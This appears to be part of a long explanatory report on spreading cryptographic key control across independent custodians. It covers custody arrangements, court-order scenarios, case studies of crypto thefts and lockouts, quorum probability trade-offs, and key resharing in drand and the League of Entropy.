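| Fireblocks | Its machines sign together with the customer's | Fireblocks 2, customer 1 | Azure in the US or EU; customer's choice |
| MPCVault | 3-of-3 | MPCVault 2, customer 1 | Google Cloud and Azure; customer's device |
| Ripple | 3-of-4 | Ripple 2, customer 2 | Ripple's environment; customer's cloud |
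| BitGo's self-custody wallet | 2-of-3 | BitGo 1, customer 2 | Customer's choice for two keys |

A recovery copy can undo the protection gained by splitting the key. Fireblocks' disaster recovery procedure rebuilds the complete private keys, and the company warns against using it regularly because it creates a single point of compromise. It recommends an offline machine with tight access controls. Whoever controls that machine and the recovery material controls the wallet, even without the quorum's approval. Ripple encrypts each machine's backup with a separate key, and restoring one requires Ripple's cooperation. According to *SEC issues investor bulletin on best practices for crypto asset custody*, the American custodian BitGo gives self-custody customers the backup key as well as their ordinary one. The customer, or a thief who steals both keys, can therefore make payments without BitGo.

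Large custodians that hold everything for the client disclose less. Grayscale, which runs a bitcoin fund, told investors that Coinbase's custody company controls the fund's keys and uses offline storage. For funds of this kind, the custodian keeps pieces of the keys in vaults around the world, including in the United States, at secret addresses. Secrecy makes burglary harder, but it also prevents clients from checking how many countries the vaults are in or whether two vaults have the same landlord.

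Ownership is easier to establish, because companies describe it to regulators and investors and risk penalties if they mislead them. Coinbase's application for a new national trust company describes a wholly owned subsidiary that would use staff from across the group and share board members with the existing custody company. In its share prospectus, BitGo (2026) names three custody companies within one group, two American and one for the Middle East.

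An audit is better evidence that a custodian follows its procedures than that its key holders are independent of each other. Coinbase's *Secure digital asset custody* cites two kinds of audit by Deloitte, SOC 1 and SOC 2 Type II, in which accountants test whether a company's controls worked over a period. BitGo reports the same kinds. Such an audit can confirm that two employees approved each withdrawal, but both may work for the same company. The ledger can prove that a multisignature wallet requires two keys, but not where those keys are. With threshold signatures, the ledger does not show that there is a quorum.

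Some claims deserve little weight. Ripple suggests that a thief who stole enough shares would still need its proprietary algorithm to rebuild a key, but Shamir published a way to combine shares in 1979, and a secret algorithm gives no protection once it leaks. Urban describes a network federated across independent organisations without naming them, so a customer would have to ask who they are. Onramp's *The New Money Stack* is sales material for custody by several institutions, but it includes the right question, which is how many independent institutions would have to collude to move the money. For many services the answer is one or two, even where the shares are in three places.

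Regulators can also limit how widely a key is spread across regions. The controls that Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA (2024), sets out for banks include generating, storing and backing up private keys in Hong Kong.

### One court order, two wallets

Suppose a 2-of-3 wallet has shares in Switzerland, Singapore and the United States, and an American court orders the American company to send the coins to an address the court controls.

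In one version, the American company is the parent of the other two and appoints their directors. It may also administer all three machines, in which case its engineers can produce the signature from their own office and the foreign staff may never learn of it. If each subsidiary has to approve payments locally, the parent needs only one of them to obey. Swiss law might forbid the Swiss subsidiary to cooperate, but that would block the signature only if the Singaporean one also refused. Meanwhile, the court can fine the parent until someone complies.

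In the other version, three companies with no common owner hold the shares. Even if the American company fully obeys the court, it can contribute only its own share, which is not enough to move the coins. It also cannot freeze them by refusing to sign, because the Swiss and Singaporean companies can move them without it. The court would need help from a court in Switzerland or Singapore, which would apply its own law.

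| Order to the American company | One company in three countries | Three unrelated companies |
|---|---|---|
| Move the coins | Works if one subsidiary complies | Fails |
| Freeze the coins | Works if one subsidiary complies | Fails |
| Obey in secret | Possible within the group | A foreign company must take part, and could notice |

The protection in the right-hand column is easy to lose. If the American company keeps a recovery copy of the whole key, or runs the policy engine while the others sign automatically, its compliance with a court order is enough to move the coins. If all three companies rent machines from one American cloud provider, an order to the provider could shut those machines down, even if enclaves prevent it from reading the key shares. And if the customer is American, the court can order the customer to request the payment, and the custodians would have no reason to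 refuse.

### Three countries, two companies

BitGo's arrangement for Wrapped Bitcoin (WBTC), a token that represents bitcoin on other blockchains, was similar to the worked example. In August 2024, BitGo held the 154,266 bitcoins backing the token in a 2-of-3 multisignature wallet, with all three keys in the United States, according to Blockworks' *BitGo moves to allay fears over WBTC custodial changes*. BitGo announced that it would spread custody across several jurisdictions and institutions through a joint venture with BiT Global, a company registered in Hong Kong.

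Protos' *How involved is Justin Sun with WBTC's new custodian BiT Global?* explains that under the first plan, BiT Global would have held one signing key and the backup key, which together made a quorum. A critic objected that the Hong Kong authorities could then control both keys. BitGo's chief executive, Mike Belshe, thought it very unlikely that one country's regulator would simply give in to another's. This was a weak answer, because with both keys in one company, Hong Kong would not have needed anyone else's agreement.

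BitGo then changed the plan. BiT Global would get one key, BitGo in the United States another, and BitGo's Singapore company the third. The keys would be in three places under three governments, but BitGo's group would still have two of them. It could move the coins without BiT Global, and BiT Global could not move them alone. An American order to BitGo would have had much the same effect as in the one-company version, as long as the Singapore company obeyed.

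In Chaos Labs' forum thread *wBTC BitGo Custody Update*, LlamaRisk, which assesses risks for lending platforms, questioned the purpose of the partnership. BitGo already had a licence in Singapore, so it could apparently have expanded there by itself. LlamaRisk also asked whether custody would be governed by the law of Hong Kong or of the British Virgin Islands, where a company with a similar name was registered. Blockworks asked how BitGo would generate the new keys and had received no reply when it published. The question mattered because BitGo could have kept a copy of any existing key it handed over.

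Concentrated control remains a concern. EconoTimes' *Wrapped Bitcoin (WBTC) Weighs Multiple Custodians for Its Reserves* (2026) reports that the project, which then had about 116,500 bitcoins in reserve, was considering several custodians to reduce its reliance on one provider. The project gave no date. It cited bitcoin funds that spread their holdings among custodians, which suggests that it may divide the coins rather than the key. Dividing the coins would limit how much a single court order could take, but each custodian could still lose or surrender its own portion without the others' involvement.

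## When separate signers failed together

BitGo's revised plan would have put three keys under three governments, but left two of them with one group of companies. Other operators have had more keys than independent custodians, and thieves have made use of it. Between 2022 and 2026, attackers took billions of dollars from exchanges, trading platforms and bridges, most of which required several signatures. (A bridge holds coins on one blockchain and issues tokens for them on another, so its keys can guard a great deal of money.)

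### Measuring independence

Custodian B is independent of custodian A if A's failure does not make B's failure more likely:

P(B fails | A fails) ≤ P(B fails)

The vertical bar means "given that". A custodian fails when an attacker obtains its share or signature through theft, pressure or deceit. For a quorum, the condition must hold no matter how many other custodians have already failed, because custodians can look independent in pairs and still fail as a group.

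Suppose five custodians each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and an attacker needs three of them to fail. If their failures are independent, the attacker succeeds about once in 100,000 years. But if all five also rely on one supplier with a 1% annual chance of failing, and its failure would make all five fail, the attacker succeeds about once in 100 years.

| | Nothing shared | One shared supplier |
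|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular custodian fails | 1% | 2% |
| Chance that a second fails, given that one has | 1% | 51% |
| Chance that a third fails, given that two have | 1% | 99% |
| Chance that at least three of the five fail | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

Someone who assessed the custodians one at a time would see the risk double in the first row but miss the thousandfold increase in the last. Requiring all five signatures instead of three would still leave the risk in the last row at 1%. The supplier would have to cut its own risk to about 1 in 100,000 to match the risk from the custodians' separate failures.

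Real custodians never quite meet the definition. If a thief has broken into A, somebody capable wants the key, so a break-in at B is more likely even if A and B have nothing in common. Investigators blame North Korean groups for seven of the nine losses below, so most of the victims faced much the same opponent. Custodians can still remove the dependencies that let an attacker reach several of them in one step.

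| Case | Signatures needed | Loss | What the signers shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | 5 of 9 | Over $600 million | A company with four keys and access to a fifth signature |
| Harmony, June 2022 | 2 of 5 | About $100 million | The company that stored the keys |
| Multichain, July 2023 | A quorum of its nodes | About $125 million | One executive's cloud account |
| WazirX, July 2024 | 4 of 6 | About $235 million | A false description of the transaction |
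| Bybit, February 2025 | 3 | About $1.5 billion | One supplier's web page |
| Drift, April 2026 | 2 of 5 | About $285 million | Misleading requests, with no delay before they took effect |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | 1 of 1, previously 2 of 2 | About $292 million | One verifier's data servers |
| Binance, October 2026 | Unclear | About $6.3 billion | The service that submitted withdrawals |
| Chainflip, November 2026 | 100 of 150 | About $12 million | Unclear |

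### Several keys, one owner

Ronin is a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity. Nine servers, called validators, each held a key to its bridge, which paid out when any five had signed. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine. Ronin's *Back to Building* describes how attackers deceived a Sky Mavis employee, used that access to get into the company's systems and reached all four validators, which left them one signature short of the five they needed.

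The missing fifth signature came from Axie DAO, a separate organisation. In November 2021 the network was so busy that Sky Mavis asked Axie DAO to help it distribute free transactions, and Axie DAO let the company sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. On 23 March 2022 the attackers used that permission to get the signature and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token tied to the dollar. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large outflows and found out six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

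A rough calculation shows how much protection had already been lost. It assumes that each operator has a 1% chance of failing in a year, and that four different operators ran the remaining four validators. An attacker would get five signatures about once in 82 million years if nine separate operators held the keys, and once in 2,000 years if one company held four of them. With Axie DAO's permission still in force, it would happen once in 100 years, the same as if Sky Mavis had held a single key to everything.

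Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) blamed the theft on the small number of validators and promised to add more. That diagnosis is incomplete, because new validators help only if different people run them and no validator signs at another's request. Ronin also raised the quorum from five to eight. It had originally chosen five to keep the bridge working, because some validators had trouble keeping up with the blockchain.

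Harmony, another blockchain company, lost about $100 million from its bridge three months later. Any two of five keys could move the money, according to an outside analyst quoted in The Block's *Harmony's $100 million hacker took control of its multi-signature wallet, analysts say*. In a statement quoted by Security Affairs, Harmony said it had encrypted the keys twice and that no single machine had access to more than one unencrypted key. But Harmony stored the keys itself instead of giving them to separate custodians, and the attacker managed to decrypt several.

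After the theft, Harmony's founder, Stephen Tse, announced that the bridge now required four of five signatures (statement reproduced in Royalty#3684 and hamzat_iii#5660, 2022). If the company still stored all the keys, this was a modest improvement, since someone who could decrypt two might well have been able to decrypt four. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus, a North Korean group. A security researcher quoted by The Record said the group typically spreads the malware used in the theft through fake job advertisements.

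Multichain ran a bridge with a threshold signature and presented its network of signing nodes as decentralised. In July 2023 its team said that Chinese police had detained the chief executive, known as Zhaojun, in May and taken his computers, phones and hardware wallets. The team also said that the signing nodes ran under his personal account with a cloud provider, and that the rest of the team could not log in. In early July someone moved about $125 million of users' assets to unknown addresses. A week later the team announced that it was closing down.

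It is still unclear who moved the money, or how. But a single arrest had left the team unable to maintain the bridge, and may also have given someone else control of the key shares. A quorum is supposed to guard against both problems, and no one could have foreseen either from the number of nodes Multichain had.

### Honest signers who approved something else

WazirX, an Indian exchange, had a second company, the custody technology firm Liminal, among its wallet's signers. The wallet required four of six signatures, three from WazirX's five signers and one from Liminal. The WazirX signers kept their keys on hardware devices. On 18 July 2024, a transaction with all four required signatures gave control of the wallet to a thief, who took about $235 million.

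WazirX said that the transaction its signers saw on Liminal's interface differed from the one they signed. Liminal replied that nobody had breached its systems and pointed to WazirX's computers. Each company hired outside investigators, who found no sign of a break-in at the company that had hired them. The quorum failed to stop the theft, and the signers could not establish afterwards where the false description of the transaction had come from.

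The cause was clearer at Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, which lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025. Three people, including the chief executive, used a web page run by Safe, the wallet's supplier, to approve what looked like a routine transfer out of an offline wallet. Attackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer and altered the page so that it behaved differently for Bybit's signers. The transaction they approved actually replaced the program that controlled the wallet. LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) attributes the attack to a North Korean group called TraderTraitor.

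Bybit's signers also had hardware devices, which protected the keys. But such devices have small screens, and for a complicated transaction they may show little more than a string of code. People then sign a transaction they can't verify, relying on the web page's description of it.

Suppose three people each have an even chance of spotting a fraudulent transaction, and one objection is enough to stop it. If they check independently, the transaction goes through one time in eight, but it goes through every time if they all rely only on the same false page.

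The attacker who stole from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, deceived its signers first and used their approvals later. A council of five controlled the platform's settings, and any two members could change them. According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), the attacker tricked two members into signing transactions that transferred control of the platform. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* explains that an ordinary Solana transaction expires about 90 seconds after signing, but these used a feature meant for offline signing that keeps a signature valid indefinitely.

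On 27 March 2026 Drift replaced a council member, which incidentally cancelled the signatures the attacker had collected. By 30 March the attacker had apparently tricked two members of the new council as well. BlockSec suggests the changeover may have helped the attacker, because people expect unusual signing requests at such a time. On 1 April the attacker used the stored approvals, which took effect at once under Drift's rules. The attacker then made the platform accept a nearly worthless token as valuable collateral, and withdrew about $285 million of real assets in 31 transactions over about 12 minutes.

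Replacing custodians therefore gave little protection while the method of deceiving them still worked. A compulsory waiting period would probably have protected Drift better. If transfers of control had taken effect a day after the council approved them, Drift's staff would have had a chance to notice this one and cancel it.

### Sound keys and a false request

Software signs many transactions without human review, and in those cases an attacker has to feed the software false information. KelpDAO's bridge released a token called rsETH on Ethereum when an outside verifier confirmed that a matching message had come from another blockchain. KelpDAO originally required two verifiers to agree but later reduced this to one, run by LayerZero Labs. That verifier was itself a group of servers that signed jointly by quorum, but all of them relied on the same pool of data servers for information about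 events on the other blockchain.

LayerZero Labs traced the attack to 6 March 2026, when someone persuaded one of its developers to download malicious code. The attackers used the developer's login sessions to reach the company's cloud systems and tampered with data servers in two regions. The altered servers gave correct answers to the company's monitoring tools and false ones to the verifier. On 18 April the attackers flooded the outside data provider that the verifier also used with traffic, so the verifier had only the altered servers left. About an hour later the verifier signed a confirmation of a message that nobody had sent, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

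Investigators found no sign that anyone had stolen a signing key. Running servers in two regions protected against a power cut or a fire, but one developer could access the servers in both.

LayerZero Labs stresses that KelpDAO chose to rely on a single verifier, but OpenZeppelin's *lessons from kelpdao hack* notes that such setups were common and appeared in default reference materials. LayerZero Labs also stresses that with a second independent verifier, the attackers would have had to deceive both at the same time. This is right, provided that the second verifier gets its data from a different source. LayerZero Labs now refuses to act as the only verifier, requires agreement between several data sources, and is writing a second program so that two different ones must approve each message. A flaw in one program could then stop messages but could not forge one by itself.

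Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost far more on 29 October 2026. Its *Security Incident Update* put the impact at about $6.3 billion. The company's first findings pointed to an engineer's laptop, from which an attacker apparently got into a service that submits withdrawals. Binance found no evidence of a leaked private key. Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews* traces the intrusion to those interviews and a malicious software download. *Binance Hit by Record-Breaking $6.3bn Hack in Largest Crypto Heist* (Poireault, 2026) reports that leading analysts blame a North Korean unit.

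The wallets were connected to the internet and paid customers around the clock without human approval. Many of the stolen coins left as ordinary payments that Binance's systems had signed. For the largest Ethereum wallet, the attacker wanted one signature that would give access to everything in it. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that since 2025 an Ethereum wallet can sign an instruction that puts it under a program's control from then on. The instruction must include the wallet's exact transaction count, which was changing every few seconds, so the attacker got Binance's system to sign fifty copies with consecutive counts. One matched, and within minutes a single transaction moved about $2.5 billion.

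Binance has not said whether it split its keys. Splitting them would have made little difference if every machine signed whatever the withdrawal service sent.

At WazirX, Bybit, Drift and Binance, the most damaging signatures changed who controlled the assets, after which the thief no longer needed the signers. A custody system can require a larger quorum for such changes than for everyday requests, along with a waiting period and a check by people who do not use the everyday software. The same precaution would apply to changes to any rule about who may use a model's weights, because carefully reviewing each use achieves little if a routine-looking update can remove the review requirement.

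### One error in everyone's code

Custodians who use a threshold signature need compatible programs, and often they run the same one. In August 2023, researchers at Fireblocks announced flaws in threshold-signature code at more than a dozen wallet companies and projects. Coinbase and ZenGo, two of those affected, had already fixed their code. In general terms, someone who controlled one of the signing machines could send the others malformed numbers, observe how they responded and eventually work out the entire key. This was possible because the code lacked a necessary check on those numbers.

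An error like this lets an attacker do with one share what should take a quorum. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of taking over each machine that holds a share of a 2-of-3 key, the error raises the chance of getting the key from 2.8% to 27%, above the 10% for a key kept whole in one place. Adding a fourth machine in another country would raise that chance to 34%.

Having each custodian use a program from a different team would help, but it would not protect against every flaw. At least one of the flaws announced in 2023 came from the published protocols, so two teams could each have implemented the protocol correctly and still produced the same flaw. Flaws in shared tools, such as the Debian error that weakened three of Tor's authority keys, can also affect otherwise unrelated programs.

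Chainflip, a service for exchanging coins between blockchains, may be the most extreme example. Each of its 150 validators held a share of the signing key, signing took 100 of them, and Chainflip replaced the key every three days. But in November 2026 someone took about $12 million using a transaction signed with that key. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that Chainflip says it has found out how the key was exposed and has prevented a repeat, but has not published its findings.

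Breaking into 100 unrelated machines within three days would take extraordinary effort for $12 million, so a fault in the software that all 150 validators ran, or in how they created each new key, seems much more likely. That remains an inference until Chainflip publishes its findings, but the case already weakens the view, which Ronin took in 2022, that having many validators is a defence in itself.

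### Six things that custodians can share

The thefts suggest six kinds of common cause, one of which is illustrated here by a court order instead of a theft. In February 2023 the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis, a company that ran a lending website, to recover assets from the wallet of a thief who had robbed a bridge called Wormhole a year earlier. Oasis complied by using the multisignature wallet that controlled its software, which required four of twelve signatures. The order helped the victims, but it also showed that a single court could obtain a quorum of signers by addressing the company behind them.

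| Shared dependency | Example | Question that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Same owner | Ronin, Harmony | Could one organisation's administrators reach a quorum? |
| Same software | The 2023 threshold-signature flaws | Would one programming error expose a quorum, or stop it? |
| Same supplier | KelpDAO | Which outside company provides something that a quorum relies on? |
| Same screen | Bybit | Can each signer check a request without using the others' tools? |
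| Same person | Multichain | Whose arrest or stolen laptop would affect a quorum? |
| Same legal power | Oasis | Which court or government could give orders to a quorum? |

These categories overlap. At Bybit, an intruder got in through one person at a supplier and changed the screen that every signer used. They are still worth checking separately, because fixing one can leave the others unfixed.

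Only the last row is mainly about countries. An international body that chose custodians only by nationality could end up with nine people from nine states who all approve requests on the same supplier's web page. Governments would also find the questions about software and suppliers harder to answer than the one about citizenship, because the answers are in contracts, access lists and source code that companies usually keep private.

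A quorum can also weaken after the system opens. Axie DAO made Ronin's bridge much weaker by granting a permission to cope with a busy month, and KelpDAO did the same to its own bridge by dropping the second verifier. Neither change altered any custodian's key. An inspection on opening day would have missed both, so custodians would need to repeat the inspection and treat every temporary permission as a change to the quorum until someone has withdrawn it.

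### The record of regulated custodians

Licensed custodians could reasonably reject the comparison with bridges and exchanges. A bridge has to sign at any hour, often without a human involved, and a small team may have written its code in a hurry. A custodian such as Coinbase keeps keys offline and answers to regulators and auditors. Neither Coinbase nor BitGo has reported a theft from its offline custody, and that record deserves some weight because both guard very large sums.

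The failures do not divide clearly by whether a firm was licensed, however. DMM Bitcoin, an exchange registered with Japan's financial regulator, lost $308 million in May 2024. The FBI said that a North Korean attacker had posed as a recruiter to reach an employee of Ginco, the exchange's wallet supplier, and that the attacker's group then probably altered a genuine payment request. Bybit had kept its stolen coins in an offline wallet with human signers, much like the arrangement custodians recommend. Prime Trust, a Nevada trust company, lost access to some of its own wallets and collapsed in 2023 without any theft.

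A custodian's security record can also leave out its customers' losses. In 2016, thieves stole about 120,000 bitcoins from the exchange Bitfinex, although BitGo held one of the three keys to each wallet. BitGo, which was not yet a licensed custodian, said it had found no breach of its servers. If that is right, the theft does not count as a breach of BitGo, but customers who expected a second company's key to protect them still lost their coins.

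The two groups are harder to compare because their losses are not equally visible. Anyone can watch a bridge's balance on a public ledger, so a large theft rarely stays secret for long. A custodian that loses a little can repay its clients from its own funds, and outsiders may never hear about it. Companies listed in the United States must report a security incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, so they would have to disclose a disaster but not a near miss. Nobody outside these firms knows how often an attacker has obtained one share and no more, which would be the best evidence of how independent the signers are.

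The thefts that become public are not a fair sample either. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) counted 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, with total losses of $972 million. Drift and KelpDAO accounted for about $577 million of that, or 59%, while the typical hack cost about $219,000. Cases become well known because the losses were large, and there is no comparable list of quorums that attackers tested and failed to break. The cases can therefore show how separate signers fail together, but not how often.

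A clean record can't show that the risk is small, either. Suppose ten regulated custodians had each operated for eight years without a theft. If each had a 3.7% risk of theft per year, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of no thefts in those 80 custodian-years. That calculation treats the ten as independent. If several of them use the same wallet software or cloud provider, their record is weaker evidence than 80 independent years would be.

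Binance has hired the outside firms Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains to review its security procedures, according to *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026). Custodians that have never had a public loss have less reason to commission such a review, and even less reason to publish the findings.

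## Lost shares, absent custodians and the choice of threshold

A quorum can also fail because the people who are supposed to use the secret cannot, even if it never leaks. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a non-profit body of cryptographers, had to cancel its 2025 election after one of its three trustees lost a key, which left the votes secret but impossible to count.

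IACR members voted for three directors and four officers from 17 October to 16 November on Helios, an open-source system that encrypts votes in the browser. Each of the three trustees generated a separate key pair, and Helios needed all three private keys to decrypt the result, as heise online's *WTF* explains. According to the IACR's notice, which Gutmann reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (2025), this rule ensured that no two trustees could work out the result or read individual votes without the third.

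Two trustees uploaded what Helios needed. The third had irretrievably lost their private key, "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" according to the notice, and resigned. The IACR reran the election from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates and electoral roll. It also changed the rule so that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result, and promised clearer written procedures, according to Turner in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*.

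Under the old rule, one trustee could block the count, but spying on the voters took all three. Now any two trustees can block the count or spy on the voters. The IACR therefore gave up the protection against two trustees colluding, which was why it had chosen the old rule, as readers pointed out in comments on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. One suggested having five trustees and requiring three to decrypt, so that the count could survive two lost keys and no two trustees could spy on the voters.

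A trial decryption before voting opened, like the yearly check on the DNS root's recovery shares, would have revealed a key that was already missing.

### A company locked out of its clients' coins

The public election page revealed the IACR's problem within days, because it showed that one trustee had uploaded nothing. Prime Trust, the Nevada custodian that collapsed in 2023, continued operating for a year and a half after a similar loss. It discovered in December 2021 that it could no longer access a group of "Legacy Wallets", according to court filings reported by The Nevada Independent. The wallets contained tens of millions of dollars in assets (Kharif (2023)).

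When customers asked to withdraw coins that the company could not move, it bought replacements with other customers' money. It did this until March 2022, according to the state's petition, which The Wealth Advisor quotes. By June 2023 it had still not regained access, and Nevada's financial regulator asked a court to appoint a receiver. Blockworks' *Nevada regulator claims Prime Trust owes customers $85.7M in fiat alone* reports that Prime Trust was then only $861,000 short of the crypto it owed, but had just $2.9 million of the $85.7 million it owed customers in ordinary money. At least part of that dollar shortfall came from buying the replacement coins.

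The court put the company into temporary receivership in July, the regulator announced (Williams, 2023, *Court approves NFID petition to place Prime Trust LLC in receivership*). Customers could not have detected the loss by watching the ledger, because the coins in the lost wallets were still at their addresses, and an address looks the same whether or not anyone can spend from it.

### What a stricter rule costs

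Suppose each custodian is out of reach 5% of the time. A 3-of-3 rule works only when all three are available, which is 0.95³, or 85.7% of the time. A 2-of-3 rule also works when exactly one is missing, and that can happen in three ways:

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 99.3%

If an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each custodian, the chance of compromising all three is 0.05³, or 0.0125%, while the chance of compromising at least two is 0.725%.

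| Rule | Custodians can act | Attacker gets a quorum |
|---|---|---|
| A single custodian | 95% | 5% |
| 3-of-3 | 85.7% | 0.0125% |
| 2-of-3 | 99.3% | 0.725% |
| 4-of-5 | 97.7% | 0.003% |
| 3-of-5 | 99.9% | 0.12% |

Relaxing the rule from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3, as the IACR did, makes a lockout about 20 times less likely and a theft 58 times more likely. Adding two custodians eases this trade-off. Lockout and theft are both less likely under a 4-of-5 rule than under 3-of-3, and both are less likely under 3-of-5 than under 2-of-3.

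These figures hold only if the custodians fail independently. If they shared so much that they always failed together, every rule in the table would give the same result as a single custodian, who is out of reach 5% of the time and has a 5% chance of compromise. For 3-of-3, availability would rise from 85.7% to 95%, but the risk of theft would be 400 times as high. For 2-of-3, availability and the risk of theft would both get worse.

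Real groups, such as the DNS root's volunteers during the pandemic, are somewhere in between. If the 5% risks stay independent but there is also a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes everyone, the risk of theft is about 1.0% for 3-of-3 and 1.7% for 2-of-3. The stricter rule then cuts the risk by less than half, and it still stops working whenever one person is away.

The table also treats every absence as temporary, but a lost share stays lost until someone replaces it, so losses add up. Suppose five custodians with a 3-of-5 rule each have a 5% chance of losing their share in any year. If nobody checks, there is a 32% chance that fewer than three shares are left after ten years. If the group checks every year and replaces whatever is missing, the chance of losing the secret over ten years is about 1.2%. For a secret that has to last, regular checks may matter more than the exact threshold.

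### Handing a key to new custodians

Custodians can use resharing, a variant of share refreshing, to replace a lost share or a colleague who has resigned. Resharing can also change the quorum, and the public key stays the same.

In the running example, custodians 1, 2 and 3 hold the shares 10, 2 and 5, and any two of them can recover the key, 7 (modulo 11). They want to hand over to three successors. Two of the old custodians are enough. Each draws a new random line that starts at their own share and sends each successor one height on it:

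| | Line | Successor 1 | Successor 2 | Successor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian 1 | 10 + 4x | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Custodian 2 | 2 + 9x | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| New share (twice the first number minus the second) | 7 + 10x | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The multipliers 2 and −1 would recover the key from the old shares of custodians 1 and 2. Each successor instead applies them to the two numbers it received, which gives a point on a new line that also starts at 7. Successors 1 and 2 hold 6 and 5, so extending the line back one step from successor 1 gives 7. To raise the quorum, the old custodians would draw curves of a higher degree instead of lines.

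This is how resharing works in drand, a program that lets several organisations generate random numbers together. drand's *Concepts* also describes a check against cheating, in which the new members use values the old members have already published, derived from their shares, to confirm that each old member started from the right number. Blockchain Commons' *Refreshing FROST Shares* describes similar options for FROST signatures, including repairing a lost share, all of which need at least a quorum of the existing members.

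According to drand's *Security Model*, a quorum of the old group and a quorum of the new one must be online and honest during a handover. The old group must therefore appoint its successors before it loses too many shares to sign.

### Former members who keep their shares

After the handover, the old shares 10 and 2 still give the secret, 7. In drand, the new members' software rejects contributions made with old shares, so a former member cannot join in, but a quorum of former members can still sign by themselves.

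The members who stay must therefore delete their old shares too. Suppose only custodian 3 leaves and keeps its old share, 5. If custodian 1 has left its old share, 10, in a forgotten backup, anyone who finds it needs only custodian 3's help to get the key.

The key can stay safe even if some custodians keep their old shares. Under a 5-of-9 rule, five real deletions leave at most four old shares, one too few to recover the key. But a custodian cannot prove that no copy exists, especially when a share is short enough to photograph. The evidence is better if the share was always inside an HSM that does not release it and witnesses watch the custodian erase it. Every further handover also leaves another set of old shares, and anyone who gathers enough surviving shares from any one set can recover the key.

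Backups can be designed to keep old key shares usable, which defeats the deletion of those shares elsewhere. In its customer manual, Ripple explains that encrypted backups of a wallet's key shares stay valid after resharing, because resharing does not change the key. The backup still holds the original devices' shares, and the recovery tool can rebuild the key from them. This is useful after a fire, but it means that replacing a custodian's device does not invalidate the share in the backup.

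### Resharing at the League of Entropy

The League of Entropy has passed keys between organisations for years. Its members use drand to publish random numbers that anyone can check. Filecoin, for example, uses them to choose which computer adds the next block to its ledger. The League was founded in 2019 by the US companies Protocol Labs and Cloudflare, the Swiss company Kudelski Security, the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Chile (Protocol Labs' *Announcing the League of Entropy Mainnet Upgrade*). Each random number comes from a threshold signature, so no member can predict it alone. A thief with a quorum of shares could predict every future number, so secretly copying the shares is as dangerous here as openly misusing them.

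The main network restarted in July 2020 with nine nodes (members' servers) and a quorum of five (drand, 2020). Handovers were unreliable at first. One on the test network that month ended with eight members instead of the expected nine (drand, 2020), and another did not finish in the time set aside (drand, *League of Entropy*, 2020). In September, a problem during resharing on the main network kept out the nodes of the company Tierion, but the existing members continued to produce numbers throughout (drand, *Mainnet Q3/2020 onboarding ceremony*, 2020).

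A later failure shows how a network's safety margin can shrink without an attacker. In May 2023, 12 nodes took part in a resharing on the test network, with a quorum of seven. Software faults left two of them without working shares. A third organisation did not update its node and stopped responding. A new employee at a fourth accidentally overwrote the node's keys. McClurg (2024), in *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February*, counts eight working nodes by the time of the next ceremony, so the network could lose only one more and still reach its quorum.

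On 21 February 2024 a faulty update made some nodes send encrypted messages to others that expected unencrypted ones. Too few nodes could talk to each other, so the network stopped for about 45 minutes. The organisers then tried to reshare, but hit further bugs and gave up, partly because it was past midnight for members in Asia. They had now abandoned two ceremonies in a row, and McClurg wrote of "ceremony fatigue". The next version of drand was meant to let members join a resharing at any time within a week. According to McClurg, the main network had never gone down.

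That next version introduced a more serious problem, which McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, calls "the worst kind of bad". From June 2024, a mistake in how drand sorted incoming messages let one member's node give another node commands that only the second node's operator should have been able to give. A dishonest member could have started a resharing, accepted it on everyone else's behalf and removed some of the others. By repeating this and lowering the quorum each time, that member could have obtained the whole key.

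An engineer at StorSwift, a League member, reported the bug on 18 February 2025 while writing a second version of drand in another programming language. The developers released a fix the next day. They are confident that nobody exploited the bug on a major network, because the remaining members would have noticed any removals. Auditors had checked the new version's cryptography, but the error was in the surrounding code, in a change of 70,000 lines. As with the wallets whose signers unknowingly approved a new owner, control over membership was more useful to an attacker than any single signature.

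An association in Zug, Switzerland, now looks after both the League and drand (Threshold Association's *Advancing Threshold Cryptography*). Its members' shares are spread across organisations but depend on one program. Project milestones on the funding site Karma list a resharing ceremony every quarter until the end of 2026. This schedule is demanding for volunteers, but they should discover a lost share within about three months.

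### What a new key can repair

The League has also replaced a key outright. It found that the signatures on one of its networks, fastnet, did not comply with a published standard. According to Randamu, the company that develops drand, members voted to cut fastnet from 21 nodes with a quorum of 11 to 14 nodes with a quorum of 8 before shutting it down, and to start a new network called quicknet. Users were told to switch by 31 October 2024. They had to install a new public key, but the new network's random numbers were as good as the old one's.

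However, people could also encrypt a message so that only fastnet's signature for a chosen future moment would open it. If the members deleted their shares when they closed fastnet, any message locked to a date after the closure can never be read. Quicknet's signatures cannot open these messages, because they come from a different key.

| Lost key | What a new key restores | What remains lost |
|---|---|---|
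| DNS root signing key | Signing, once resolvers trust the new key | Nothing |
| IACR election key | The ability to hold another election | The votes already cast |
| Key to a cryptocurrency wallet | Nothing | The coins |
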